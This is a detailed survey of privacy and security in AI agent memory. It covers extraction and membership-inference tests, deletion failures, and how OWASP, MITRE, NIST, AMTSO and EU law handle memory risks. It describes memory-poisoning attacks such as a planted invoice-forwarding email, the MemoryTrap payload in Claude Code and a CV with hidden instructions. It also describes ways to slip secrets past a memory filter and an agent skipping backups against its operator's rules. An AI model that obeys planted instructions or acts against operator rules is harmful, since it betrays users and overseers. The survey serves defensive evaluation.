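Storing only key facts cut extraction by about 60% on both models and lowered the share of correct answers by about five percentage points. With the original messages in memory, retrieving more of them increased both correct answers and extraction. For Gemma, retrieving six items instead of one raised correct answers from 46% to 66% and extraction from 47% to about 90%. With only key facts in memory, retrieving more did not affect extraction, because most of the strings were no longer stored.

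However, a random token is easy for a summariser to drop, and users want summaries to keep details such as door codes and diagnoses. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted sentences containing details such as a user's new door code and the building manager's name. The largest model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B, copied the exact secret into a summary or an extracted fact in 60 of 71 cases. The two studies used different models and prompts, but the difference in results suggests that the 60% reduction would not hold for secrets that look worth remembering.

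### Confirming what the attacker already suspects

Membership inference means working out whether a known record is in a system's private data. In the main tests by Chen, Pang and Wang, the attacker has the exact statement and wants to know whether the agent has stored it. A helper model writes five questions, each about one detail of the statement, and adds a follow-up such as "How do you know?" It then scores how closely the agent's replies match the statement.

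The follow-up is needed because an agent can often guess a fact from related memories. In one example, the memory recorded that a shopping app sends out promotions, but not that the user relied on the app for them. When asked a plain question, the agent replied as though she did. When the question also asked for supporting evidence, the agent said that she "likely" did and explained its inference. Without the follow-ups, the attack could identify no stored statements at the strict threshold the researchers used.

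That threshold allows the attack to wrongly flag 1% of statements that are not in memory. The table gives the percentage of stored statements that the attack identified, as a range across three sets of conversations. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B.

| What the attacker can see | Mem0 | MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Replies only | 45.2–83.8 | 56.7–91.4 |
| Replies and the model's probability for each word | 55.9–87.2 | 63.4–92.0 |
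| The above, plus the memories retrieved | 87.5–98.8 | 86.4–99.0 |

Instructing the agent not to reveal, confirm or deny stored details barely helped. On one set of conversations with Mem0, the rate for an attacker who saw only replies fell from 72.1% to 68.9%.

These rates are high, but how much an attacker learns depends on how good the initial guesses are. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 statements and only 10 are in memory. At the replies-only rates, the attack would correctly flag five to nine of them and wrongly flag about ten others, so more than half of its positive results would be wrong. The attacker must also be able to question an agent that draws on the victim's memory. That is plausible with a shared office assistant or a stolen account, but a stranger whose own account has a separate memory would learn nothing this way.

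### When a search returns someone else's record

*Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) includes a test of a memory that pools records from different customers, using 115 simulated retail tasks, 53 customers and notes from 910 earlier sessions. In 86 tasks (75%), the top five notes retrieved included another customer's record. But the agent accessed another customer's data in only one task, the same number as with no memory.

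The search results showed a serious leak because the system failed to keep customers apart, but the model did not act on the leak in these tasks. A tester would have to inspect both the search results and the agent's actions to discover this. The result might differ with another request, or if a customer deliberately asked about other people. *Whose Credential Is It?* treats the retail test as a limit on where account misuse occurs and warns against reading it as proof that memory is safe in that setting.

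Separating memories more strictly can make agents worse at completing tasks together. *CoMemBench* (2026) compared agents that passed each other only the planned handovers with agents that shared their full context. On coding tasks, full sharing raised the success score from 0 to 16.0 but lowered the information isolation score from 89.4 to 71.9. A tester who reported only the isolation score would therefore favour the set-up that completed none of the work.

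### Sharing a permitted memory in the wrong setting

An agent can also leak a memory that it is allowed to use. CIMemories (Mireshghallah et al., 2025) tests this with invented user profiles and tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), CIMemories labels whether each personal detail is appropriate to share in each task. Sharing medical history in a loan application, for example, would be inappropriate.

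*It Takes Two* (2026) used the benchmark to test a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. After 48 tasks, the model had inappropriately disclosed about 26% of the personal details at least once. A version trained to make better disclosure decisions stayed below 5%. Because a detail counts as leaked from the first time the model discloses it, the rate cannot fall as the tasks accumulate. The rate measures the share of details leaked, not the chance that any single letter or application contains a leak.

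*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that a large part of the benchmark's public release has empty labels, which makes results hard to reproduce. Many of the memories also make sense only when read together, so a system that separates them changes their meaning. The study used PersistBench instead.

### Access rules that change over time

In these tests, the rules about who may know what mostly stay the same, but *GateMem* (2026) tests an assistant whose users share one memory while permissions change. Its 91 episodes are set in medical practices, offices, schools and households, and average 13 people and 223 messages or events each. A patient's relative might be allowed to know appointment times but not lab results. Later messages can revise a fact, change someone's access or ask the assistant to forget something, all in ordinary language.

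The tester pauses the conversation at 2,218 points in these episodes and asks a question on behalf of a particular person. The assistant knows who is asking and can see the access policy, but does not know what the question is testing. Of these questions, 728 are legitimate requests, 727 are attempts to get information the person should not have, and 763 are attempts to recover something after a deletion request. Many of the attempts are indirect. In one medical episode, a family member asks whether a chart is for dermatology or for a sexually transmitted infection. An agent with A-MEM gave a partly redacted answer that still revealed which it was.

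The table shows GPT-5.4's results, in percent, for two of the four settings. Each cell gives the medical result first and the office result second.

| Memory design | Legitimate requests answered | Access violations | Deletion failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the model's input | 91.4; 89.6 | 10.4; 33.9 | 2.3; 4.5 |
| Plain search | 64.8; 74.0 | 25.0; 29.8 | 7.9; 9.5 |
| Search with policy information | 37.1; 76.0 | 10.9; 19.9 | 4.0; 6.3 |
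| A-MEM | 65.7; 79.2 | 24.0; 31.0 | 6.8; 11.7 |
| Mem0 | 38.1; 40.3 | 28.1; 16.4 | 5.6; 14.4 |

*GateMem* calculates a single score by multiplying the share of legitimate requests answered by the pass rates on the other two tests. In the office setting, the whole-history design scores 56.5 and the policy-aware search scores 57.0, although one violated access rules in 34% of attempts and the other in 20%. A company choosing an assistant would therefore need to see the separate rates.

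The failure rates also include some responses that disclosed nothing. After a deletion request, the assistant is supposed to say that it has no such memory, so refusing because the person lacks permission counts as a deletion failure. The judge model's labels otherwise closely matched those of human reviewers, with rates that differed by at most about one percentage point.

The design with the fewest deletion failures in the table did not delete anything. It kept the whole conversation in the model's input, including the information the user wanted deleted, and the model usually declined to repeat that information. *GateMem* states that it tests what users can get from the assistant and does not certify that the information has been deleted from the underlying databases.

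### One door code in five places

In an example from Ameur and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant that her new door code is 74200. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and records the code as a separate fact. A week later it writes a profile of Alice that draws on the summary. Alice then asks the assistant to forget her message. The table traces the code through the system and adds an unfinished task to the original example.

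| Place | What may remain after the deletion | How a tester could look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | The message, in parts of the database file that the software has marked as free but not overwritten | Search the raw contents of every file |
| Summary | The daily summary, the extracted fact and the later profile | Read everything the system wrote after seeing the message |
| Search index | A numerical version of the text, hidden from searches but still in the file | Compare it with the numerical versions of possible sentences |
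| Active plan | A step such as "Send the courier code 74200 on Friday" | Let the task continue and check what the agent does |
| Snapshot | A complete copy from the night before | Restore it and repeat the other checks |

If Alice asks for her door code and the assistant does not give it, the code could still be in any of these places. The search might have ranked the summary just below the cut-off, and a differently worded question might retrieve it. The model might have found the code but refused to repeat it. An agent halfway through a task might already have the code in its plan and not need to search for it. Someone who steals the files could read the code without using the assistant's search.

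Ameur and colleagues gave Mem0 six messages, two of which contained three secrets between them, then searched for the relevant memories and deleted every match. None of the remaining active memories mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the system's files. One reason was that Mem0's delete operation copies the deleted memory's text into a history database. Ameur and colleagues also cite the benchmark *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), which found that current memory systems rarely complete a forget request from start to finish.

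Deleted information can also survive in another medium. *MemLeak* (2026) tests whether an agent can recover a fact from an image it has kept after the user withdraws the fact in another form. Three judge models assess each answer, which counts as a leak if at least two flag it. When only one flagged a leak, human reviewers agreed with the panel's "no leak" verdict 37.5% of the time, so narrow passes in such tests are worth rechecking.

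### Deleting the message but keeping the summary

The Workday study also tested what happens to planted strings when a user asks the agent to forget them. The researchers compared several deletion methods with a matched control in which they deleted nothing. This part used only 50 chat histories.

When the memory held original messages, the attacker recovered 79% of the strings from Gemma before deletion and none afterwards. When the memory held key facts, deleting only the original message had no measurable effect. The attacker recovered 21% of the strings from Gemma's summaries with or without the deletion. With GPT-4o-mini, the attacker recovered 20% without the deletion and 22% with it, a difference well within the margin of error.

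The study's headline figure is that about 20% of the strings remained recoverable after deletion. Most of the other 80% were already unrecoverable before the deletion, probably because the summaries had left them out. The deletion removed nothing from the summaries, so the figure does not show that deletion worked in 80% of cases.

Three other methods reduced recovery to zero on both models. One regenerated the summaries from the cleaned messages, another removed the string from every layer and dropped any entries left empty, and a third replaced the string with a redaction marker. The test system had only two layers, and the researchers knew exactly which string to look for. A system asked to forget a real user's divorce or illness would have to find paraphrases, which a search for an exact string would miss.

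### What it costs to delete every derived copy

Ameur and colleagues designed LinEra to make deleted data unreadable without anyone having to find the copies. LinEra encrypts every stored item, and it calculates a summary's key from the keys of everything the model could see while writing that summary. When Alice asks the system to forget her message, LinEra permanently removes its ability to calculate that message's key. The system can then no longer decrypt the summary, the extracted fact or the profile, even in an old backup.

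The test used a simulated attacker who had every file and the system's current keys. The attacker recovered information on 70 of 71 planted secrets after ordinary deletion, on 67 when each item had its own independent key, and on none with LinEra. In 60 of the 67 cases, the exact secret was readable in something the model had written. In some of the other seven, the attacker learned only what the secret was about.

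LinEra also erases memories that have nothing to do with the secret, because it cannot detect which parts of the input a model used and so treats all of it as a source. In a test with a smaller model, deleting 35 planted messages erased 526 items. A narrower rule that counted only the three most similar sources erased 56 items, but left the subject of three secrets readable.

If a memory draws on $f$ messages and the user forgets a random share $p$ of all messages, the chance of losing the memory is about

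$$1 - (1-p)^f.$$

Lin and colleagues report that in LinEra's largest test, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of derived memories when they were session summaries and 3.8% when they were extracted facts. The gap arises because a memory based on more messages is more likely to disappear. At that deletion rate, a memory based on 4 messages has a 4% chance of disappearing, and one based on 100 messages has a 63% chance. The session summaries drew on 182 messages on average, because the model read earlier summaries while writing new ones. The model extracted facts from four messages at a time, without looking at earlier memories.

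Much of the damage can be repaired. With session summaries, the loss had halved accuracy in answering questions. Accuracy returned to its original level after the model rewrote the affected summaries from the surviving messages, which took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. A system that discards the original messages after summarising could not make this repair.

Writing memories from short extracts seems the better choice here, since those memories also answered questions more accurately before any deletion. But they contained 68 of the 71 secrets word for word, compared with 60 for session summaries. A developer who adopted short extracts without a way to delete derived copies would therefore leave slightly more secrets behind.

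When fitted to an existing product, LinEra can delete most memories in order to forget a few messages. Mem0 gives its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts, so almost every memory counts as derived from almost every recent message. In the six-message test, forgetting the two messages that contained secrets left only 1 of 11 memories.

### Working out a deleted secret from what is left

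Even LinEra does not address other messages that reveal the same information. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the chief financial officer's wife. The assistant deletes the message that said so, but the fact can still be worked out from four other records. A contract names the firm, a company filing names its owner, a note about a dinner names the owner's husband, and a staff list gives his job.

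MemCut contains 456 secrets of this kind in 15 invented conversations, which average nearly 2,900 turns. A secret typically has eight pieces of supporting evidence, which can be combined in about 16 ways to reveal it. A deletion succeeds only if none of these combinations remains. People designed the secrets and the evidence, and a language model wrote the dialogue.

After each deletion, Zhang and colleagues ask a model a multiple-choice question about the secret under two conditions. To test native recovery, they give it whatever the memory system's own search returns. To test residual recovery, they give it every surviving item that comes from the original disclosure or the known evidence. The model may decline to answer, and it has to choose correctly with the options in two different orders.

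The controls make it unlikely that the model was guessing. An independent model recovered 96–99% of the secrets from the combined evidence. It recovered none from the best single piece of evidence, from the conversation with the evidence and the disclosure removed, or from the question alone.

The table shows native and residual recovery, in percent, with the model Qwen3.8-Flash. The first type of deletion removes the disclosure and everything derived from it. The second also removes ten other turns, which the model selects from the twenty that best match the request.

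| Memory system | Disclosure deleted: native | Disclosure deleted: residual | Ten more turns deleted: native | Ten more turns deleted: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over single turns | 56.6 | 97.8 | 7.5 | 41.4 |
| Search over whole sessions | 19.7 | 97.4 | 10.7 | 64.3 |
| MemoryBank | 41.9 | 95.8 | 13.4 | 72.6 |
| Nemori | 53.3 | 91.7 | 25.2 | 57.2 |
| LightMem | 62.9 | 90.4 | 19.5 | 39.3 |

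The first type of deletion covers the same items that LinEra would make unreadable, and it left at least 90% of the secrets recoverable. In the system that searches whole sessions, a tester who only questioned the assistant would have concluded that about four in five secrets were gone. But the same model worked out nearly all of them when it was given the surviving evidence directly.

The results are good evidence that information can be recoverable even when an assistant doesn't mention it, but they don't show how often this happens in practice. Residual recovery is not an attack success rate, because the model received exactly the items that mattered, whereas a real attacker would have to pick them out of thousands of messages. The secrets were also designed to leave several overlapping trails, and nobody knows how many real secrets do.

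Deleting more turns from the same list of candidates helped little. The first twenty search results contained only about half of the evidence for a secret. Deleting all twenty lowered residual recovery by at most 6.5 percentage points more than deleting only the ten the model chose. When Zhang and colleagues let the model choose its ten from sixty candidates, residual recovery fell by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points. The search had missed evidence that mentioned the right people and companies but shared few words with the deletion request.

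*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests a similar problem with information that the memory stores in separate parts, so that the complete text no longer appears anywhere. It counts a reconstruction only if it can be attributed to the agent's exposure to the information before the deletion. Such reconstructions remained common. The benchmark also distinguishes between recovering the information, writing it back into memory, and recalling it in a later session, which a single leak score would combine. An agent that reconstructs Alice's door code while answering a question may save the answer as a new memory, which would undo the deletion. A filter that stops the agent from saving the exact text again can prevent this, but it doesn't remove existing traces.

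To keep the secret in the MemCut example, the assistant would have to forget some of the contract, the filing and the staff list, which are ordinary business records that the user may need for other work. Zhang and colleagues count how many of the deleted turns were not evidence for the secret, but they do not measure how much worse the assistant becomes at its other tasks.

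## What do security frameworks and technical standards ask for?

Researchers designed almost all the tests described so far for use in their own studies. A company choosing an agent is more likely to turn to guidance from a security organisation, a government agency or a standards body. That guidance is more helpful if it names the risk, calls for a control (a safeguard, such as checking the source of an entry before saving it), specifies a repeatable test and sets a pass mark.

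By late October 2026, several organisations had identified memory poisoning as a risk and recommended controls against it, but few had explained how to test for it. The most specific test guidance was a first draft, and it covered products that protect agents rather than the agents themselves.

### How the main catalogues describe the risk

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its list of common web security flaws, also publishes top-ten lists for AI. OWASP (2025) released its list for agents on December 9, 2025, after consulting more than 100 experts. The sixth entry, ASI06, covers memory and context poisoning.

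The co-lead of that entry explains it with a real case in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026). Cisco researchers found a vulnerability in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and named it MemoryTrap. In the attack, a developer copies a software project and asks the agent for help. The agent offers to install missing packages, and the developer agrees. A malicious payload then reaches the agent's persistent memory and its global hooks, scripts that can affect every interaction. Because Claude Code placed user memories in the system prompt, the instructions a model gives highest priority, the payload could influence other projects and survive a reboot.

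After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. This closed the path Cisco had found, but the co-lead asks how many other tools still trust their stored state in the same way. The case also suggests that filters that check what a model saves can miss tampering, since an installed package may be able to change the agent's files directly.

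*OWASP ASI06*, security vendor PointGuard AI's page on the entry, recommends checking content before saving it, separating memories by user and customer, scoring them by provenance, letting unverified ones expire, and having people review high-risk recalls. These controls address real weaknesses, but a company could adopt all of them and still not know how well they work. In MemPoison, some attacks got past even combined checks at writing and retrieval.

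OWASP's list for language-model applications includes *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry on the search indexes behind RAG. These indexes store embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The entry describes five risks: unauthorised access, leaks and conflicts between sources, reconstruction of the original text from its embedding, poisoning, and unwanted changes in the model's behaviour. In one example, a job applicant uses white text on a white background to hide an instruction in their CV for the hiring system to recommend them. In another, retrieval makes a model's reply to someone worried about student debt accurate but less sympathetic.

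The entry recommends four groups of controls, and two of them are difficult to apply to agent memory. The first is to accept data only from trusted and verified sources. A company can do this with a collection of its own manuals, but an assistant that reads incoming email has to process text from strangers. The second is to keep detailed, unchangeable logs of retrieval. If those logs include the retrieved text, they will preserve information that a user later asks the agent to delete, and the entry does not cover deletion.

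OWASP has since published a 2026 edition of this list, which still includes vector and embedding weaknesses, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The entry has the same scope but is now LLM09, and LLM08 now refers to hidden context exposure, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. A contract that cites "LLM08" without a year is therefore ambiguous. For the new edition, OWASP checked its community vote against 7,714 recorded incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. That is better evidence than a vote alone, but a risk's place on the list still doesn't show how likely a particular agent is to fail.

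MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* defines technique AML.T0080 as manipulating the context that an agent's model uses, in order to change its behaviour persistently. The technique has one variant for memory and another for the earlier messages in a conversation thread. The technique and its variants are among 14 agent techniques and sub-techniques added to ATLAS through a collaboration with the security company Zenity.

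PromptRiskDB, which reproduces the memory variant, lists a single mitigation for it, AML.M0031. ATLAS gives security teams a common name for an attack, which helps them compare incidents, but the entry doesn't include a procedure for reproducing the attack. The definition also requires an adversary, so it wouldn't cover an assistant that used an outdated address on its own.

### Requirements that an auditor could check

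OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is closer to something a buyer could use. Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements, which OWASP intends to be testable, and chapter 8 covers memory, embeddings and vector databases. Each requirement has one of three levels: level 1 for every AI system, level 2 for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure. OWASP suggests that most systems in production should meet at least level 2. A companion wiki gives audit steps, tools and the evidence to collect for every requirement.

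OWASP illustrates the format with a requirement from the chapter on agents: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An auditor can answer yes or no by checking the schedule and the logs. This works well for a control that is either in place or not, but less well for a memory filter, which may be present and correctly configured and still miss a fifth of attacks. To judge the filter, an auditor would also need a set of test attacks and a maximum number of misses allowed.

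Absolute requirements are also hard to verify. *V4. Model Memory and Storage*, part of an early draft of a similar standard, requires developers to ensure that one user cannot retrieve another's long-term data or insert false records into it. A test can reveal a violation but cannot prove that none is possible, however many tests the system passes.

A file list for OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* lists tests for indirect prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data and manipulation of embeddings. Version 0.8 of AIVSS, OWASP's system for scoring the severity of vulnerabilities, has a section on manipulating agent memory and context. A severity score helps a security team decide which flaw to fix first, but does not measure how often an attack succeeds.

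OWASP's *2. Input threats*, part of its AI Exchange, suggests logging the source of each memory write, the agent or session that made it, the time, the store, and either a summary or a hash of the content. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, so investigators can check whether an entry has changed without keeping a readable copy. These logs would show where the invoice preference came from, information the software lost when it stored the preference. Hashes also conflict less with deletion than summaries do, although someone could still work out a short, predictable entry by hashing guesses until one matches.

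In *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, the research institute RAND asks organisations to disable, encrypt or purge stored memory they no longer need, so that AI systems cannot retrieve it. Blocking retrieval is a weaker goal than erasing the information. Mem0 would have met the weaker goal in the test by Ameur and colleagues, even though the secrets were still in its files.

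### What 55 test cases show about a memory filter

OWASP also has a reference implementation for ASI06, software called Agent Memory Guard that sits between an agent and its memory store and checks every read and write. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, it looks for signs of prompt injection, secrets and personal data, changes to protected entries, and entries of unusual size. It also uses hashes to detect changes to entries that should never change. A policy file determines whether the software allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks an entry. Operators can restore the memory to an earlier snapshot.

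The project's benchmark has 40 attack payloads and 15 harmless samples. The guard caught 37 of the attacks, a recall of 92.5%, and raised no false alarms. It caught every prompt injection and every attempt to change a protected entry. It missed two access tokens slightly longer than the fixed length it matches, and a file of 58,913 bytes, just under the size limit.

Even if the 40 attacks were a random sample of those an agent will face, the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about 80% to 98%. With only 15 harmless samples, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 22%. At that rate, an agent that saves 50 legitimate entries a day would lose about 11. The results by category are even less certain. One miss brought the size category down to 80%, which implies it had only five payloads.

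The project's creator, Vaishnavi Gudur, chose the payloads by hand, which is probably a bigger problem than sampling error. The tests show that the detectors recognise the patterns they look for, not how often they would stop an attacker who had read the rules. The software and its sample policy are public. An attacker could encode a secret or split it into pieces to get it past a detector that looks for the original string, although knowing the rules would not help an attacker change a protected entry. Gudur has said that tests against attackers who adapt to the rules are planned.

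The benchmark also starts every test with a guard that has no previous state. This makes the tests easy to repeat, but it disables a check that compares an entry's size with its earlier size and would probably have caught the large file. More importantly, the benchmark scores the detectors on individual inputs and does not track an agent's behavior in later sessions. An entry such as "User wants outgoing invoices forwarded to this address" contains no password or obvious command. The guard might flag the email address as personal data, but it would then also flag a forwarding rule that the user really wanted.

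A related benchmark, AgentThreatBench, is now part of inspect_evals, a shared collection of tests for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Help Net Security reports that the benchmark will gain payloads written with knowledge of the guard's published rules. Inclusion in the collection makes the benchmark easier for other testers to run but does not set a passing score.

### NIST's work in 2026

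The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary guidance that many US companies treat as a benchmark. Its AI centre, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the start of 2026, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov reports that a recent executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in official communications and non-statutory documents. NIST's new guidance on "SI agents" therefore covers the same kind of system as its earlier work on AI agents.

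In January, the centre asked companies and researchers for information about securing agents. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* lists indirect prompt injection among the risks and asks how to measure an agent's security. The notice's only mention of memory is "memory management vulnerabilities", an old type of software flaw in which a program mishandles the computer's working memory.

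NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The law firm Pillsbury expects it to cover security controls, identity, interoperability, and methods for testing agents. A memory test would fit under the testing methods, but Pillsbury does not mention one.

NIST then held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants and published a road map, Internal Report 8621, which sets no deadlines. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and may extend its guidance on logging to cover provenance. Workshop participants noted that investigators need records of prompts, outputs and tool calls, but those records may contain sensitive information that needs protection. The same conflict affects memory.

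On October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. Their main new term, "SI control incident", refers to an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or controls. According to The National Law Review, an action counts as instructed if either the operator or an adversary directed it, including through prompt injection.

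If an agent forwarded an invoice because of the planted email, the agencies would therefore not class it as a control incident, though it could still be a cybersecurity incident. But if an agent learned from its own accurate records that it could skip backups, and then skipped them on a live server against its operator's rules, this might count as a control incident, because nobody told it to skip them. Investigators would struggle to tell the two cases apart if the memory did not record where the agent got the rule it followed.

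Under the practices, organisations should also rebuild from verified copies before restarting an agent. The National Law Review lists model weights, the software that runs the agent, container images (packaged copies of software) and tool settings, but not the agent's memory. A team that restored everything on that list and then reconnected the old memory could bring back a harmful entry. The agencies also suggest replaying an incident to check that stronger controls would have caught it. If a stored entry caused the incident, the replay would need a copy of the memory from the time of the incident.

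On October 27, NIST published ten principles for managing agents' identities. They give each agent its own identity, which can be traced to whoever launched it, along with minimal, temporary access and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they also keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions. This separation could limit the damage from poisoned memory. If an agent had permission to send invoices only to existing clients, a false preference in its memory could not make it send one to an attacker. But if the job required it to email new addresses, the permission system might not flag an attacker's address.

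Biometric Update's summary does not mention memory. The principles are a blog post rather than a standard, and NIST plans to publish a practice guide with example systems later. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

### International guidance and private schemes

Intelligence and cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services" on April 30, 2026. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) lists the guidance's five classes of risk: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. None is specific to memory, but a poisoned memory entry could fall under several. The agencies advise organisations to introduce agents gradually and keep reassessing them as threats change.

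The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA) has published standards specifically for testing. WDTA (2024) provides a framework for testing generative AI applications, including the embeddings and vector databases used in RAG. WDTA launched a second standard, for testing single agents while they run, on July 11, 2025, according to TechIntelPro's *WDTA Unveils AI STR Series for Secure Single AI Agent Testing* (2025). Precize's *Single AI Agent Runtime Security Testing Standards* says this standard, AI-STR-04, applies to agents that interact with memory, tools and outside data. These descriptions show that the standard covers memory, but they don't show whether its tests follow a planted item into a later session.

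The security vendor Pillar Security lists *Untested Memory Persistence Attacks* as a risk in its own right in its SAIL 2.0 framework (item 4.9). In its example, an attacker poisons a memory store that all later sessions use, but the targeted company's security testers have checked only a single session. Pillar recommends testing for injection across sessions and checking the integrity of memory over time, but does not say how many sessions to run or what result would be acceptable.

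Pillar links this item to requirements B001 and A005 of AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, and to ISO controls A.6.2.4 and A.7.4, which appear to come from ISO/IEC 42001. The links show that the vendor considers the subjects related, but they are not evidence that an AIUC-1 certificate or an ISO audit requires a test of memory across sessions. OWASP describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for managing AI systems and AISVS as its implementation-level complement.

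Security testing software is also starting to cover memory. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) assesses how well Microsoft's toolkit supports testing agents against several attacks, including memory poisoning. The assessment can help a company choose a tool, but the company would still have to decide what to test and what result to accept.

### The documents side by side

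The table shows the main documents' answers to the four questions as of late October 2026. It includes the draft test guidelines from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a group of security companies and testing laboratories.

| Document and status | Names a memory risk? | Asks for a control? | Specifies a repeatable test? | Sets a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, ASI06 (published December 2025) | Yes, in its title | Yes, according to PointGuard AI | None in the co-lead's explanation | None in the co-lead's explanation |
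| OWASP, LLM08:2025 (published; now LLM09:2026) | Yes, risks 1–5 | Yes, strategies 1–4 | No | No |
| MITRE, AML.T0080 (published) | Yes, memory variant AML.T0080.000 | One mitigation, AML.M0031 | No | No |
| OWASP, AISVS 1.0 (published) | Yes, chapter 8 | Yes, chapter 8 | Audit steps in its wiki | Yes or no for each requirement |
| OWASP, AIVSS (version 0.8) | Yes, section 3.6.6 | Includes a mitigation factor, section 3.4.1 | A scoring procedure, section 3.4.0 | Severity bands, section 3.5.2 |
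| NIST request for information (January 2026) | No | Asks for suggestions | Asks how to measure agent security | No |
| Five-country guidance (published April 2026) | No class specific to memory | General practices in five phases | None in Edwards's summary | None in Edwards's summary |
| AMTSO guidelines (draft 0.1, June 2026) | Yes, attack type 5, page 6 | No, it addresses testers | Partly, pages 6–9 | None in its rules on outcomes and repeated runs |
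| US incident practices (voluntary, October 16, 2026) | None in The National Law Review's summary | General controls, practices 1–7 | Replay of an incident, practice 7 | None in the same summary |
| NIST identity principles (blog post, October 27, 2026) | None in Biometric Update's summary | Identity and access controls | None in the same summary | None in the same summary |
| Pillar Security, SAIL 2.0 (vendor framework) | Yes, item 4.9 | Yes, tests across sessions | Scenarios without a procedure | No |

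AISVS has the clearest pass mark, but it applies to each requirement rather than to how often attacks succeed. No entry in the table sets a maximum rate for poisoning, leaks or failed deletion. The table does not cover the WDTA standards, AIUC-1, ISO/IEC 42001, ETSI's AI security standards, or NIST's control overlays and taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, so it does not show whether any of them sets such a limit.

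### The most specific test and what it omits

AMTSO's draft *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (version 0.1, June 18, 2026) explain how to test products that claim to protect agents, such as a filter on memory writes or a monitor on outgoing messages. The draft covers attacks that write malicious instructions into memory and take effect in a later task or through another agent.

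A test using the invoice email would go roughly as follows under these guidelines. The tester first runs the sequence without the security product to confirm that the email can lead the agent to forward an invoice. AMTSO recommends repeating this matched control after the main test, in case an update to the model or a tool has changed the result. The tester also checks that the agent can complete ordinary tasks in the same environment. For the main test, the tester switches the product on, lets the agent read the email, and keeps the agent's memory for a later session in which the user asks the agent to bill a client. The tester has to describe which stored information carries over. Because models behave differently from run to run, the tester repeats the test where this affects the result and reports the range of outcomes.

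AMTSO divides the outcomes into six classes: the product prevented the harm, the product detected the attack but did not stop it, the model refused on its own, the model recognised something suspicious but nothing blocked the harmful action, the attack succeeded, or the result was inconclusive. Separating the model's refusals from the product's actions is useful because a product that did nothing could otherwise get credit for the model's caution.

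These classes do not fit memory attacks perfectly. The planted preference may be in memory but fail to reach the model because the search does not return it, as often happened on Graphiti in MemoryDojo. The attack then fails even though the product did nothing to stop it and the model had nothing to refuse. The result is not inconclusive either, if the tester can see what the search returned.

AMTSO also gives a product credit for stopping the harm at any point. If a monitor blocks the forwarded invoice three weeks after the agent read the email, the product passes, even though the false preference is still in memory. This is a fair way to compare products with different designs, but the user remains exposed if the agent later acts through a channel that the monitor does not cover. A tester would find this remaining risk only by inspecting the memory, which AMTSO suggests as one source of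 evidence, or by running further tasks.

The guidelines describe memory attacks as "difficult to test consistently" and rank them last in importance among five types. They advise testers who cover only some types to start at the top of the list, so a laboratory could follow the guidelines without testing memory attacks. None of the five types covers failed deletion or an agent that acts on outdated information when no attacker is involved.

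The sections on test cases, outcomes and repeatability also leave the tester to decide how many later tasks to run, how much legitimate material the memory should already contain, and how many times to repeat a run. These choices can change a result substantially, as the effect of earlier conversations in MemoryDojo showed. Two laboratories could both follow AMTSO's draft but start with different memory contents, and publish very different scores for the same product.

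## What does the law require, and what do developers disclose?

The EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, both create duties that cover at least some failures of agent memory, and regulators can fine companies that neglect those duties. AMTSO's draft and OWASP's lists bind a company only if a contract requires it to follow them.

Most of these duties require a company to manage a risk by taking suitable measures and being ready to justify them. A duty to measure the risk by a common method would go further, because companies would have to run the same test and buyers could compare the results. As of late October 2026, neither the GDPR nor the AI Act's main articles on security and model evaluation (Articles 15 and 55) prescribe such a test for memory.

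### Which agents Article 15 covers, and from when

Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but only for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under the EU laws listed in Annex I, or because its intended purpose appears in Annex III. Those purposes include assessing creditworthiness and screening job applicants, so Article 15 would apply to a recruitment agent that remembers earlier applicants. An agent that sends invoices probably fits neither description, so the article would not apply to the false forwarding preference in the running example.

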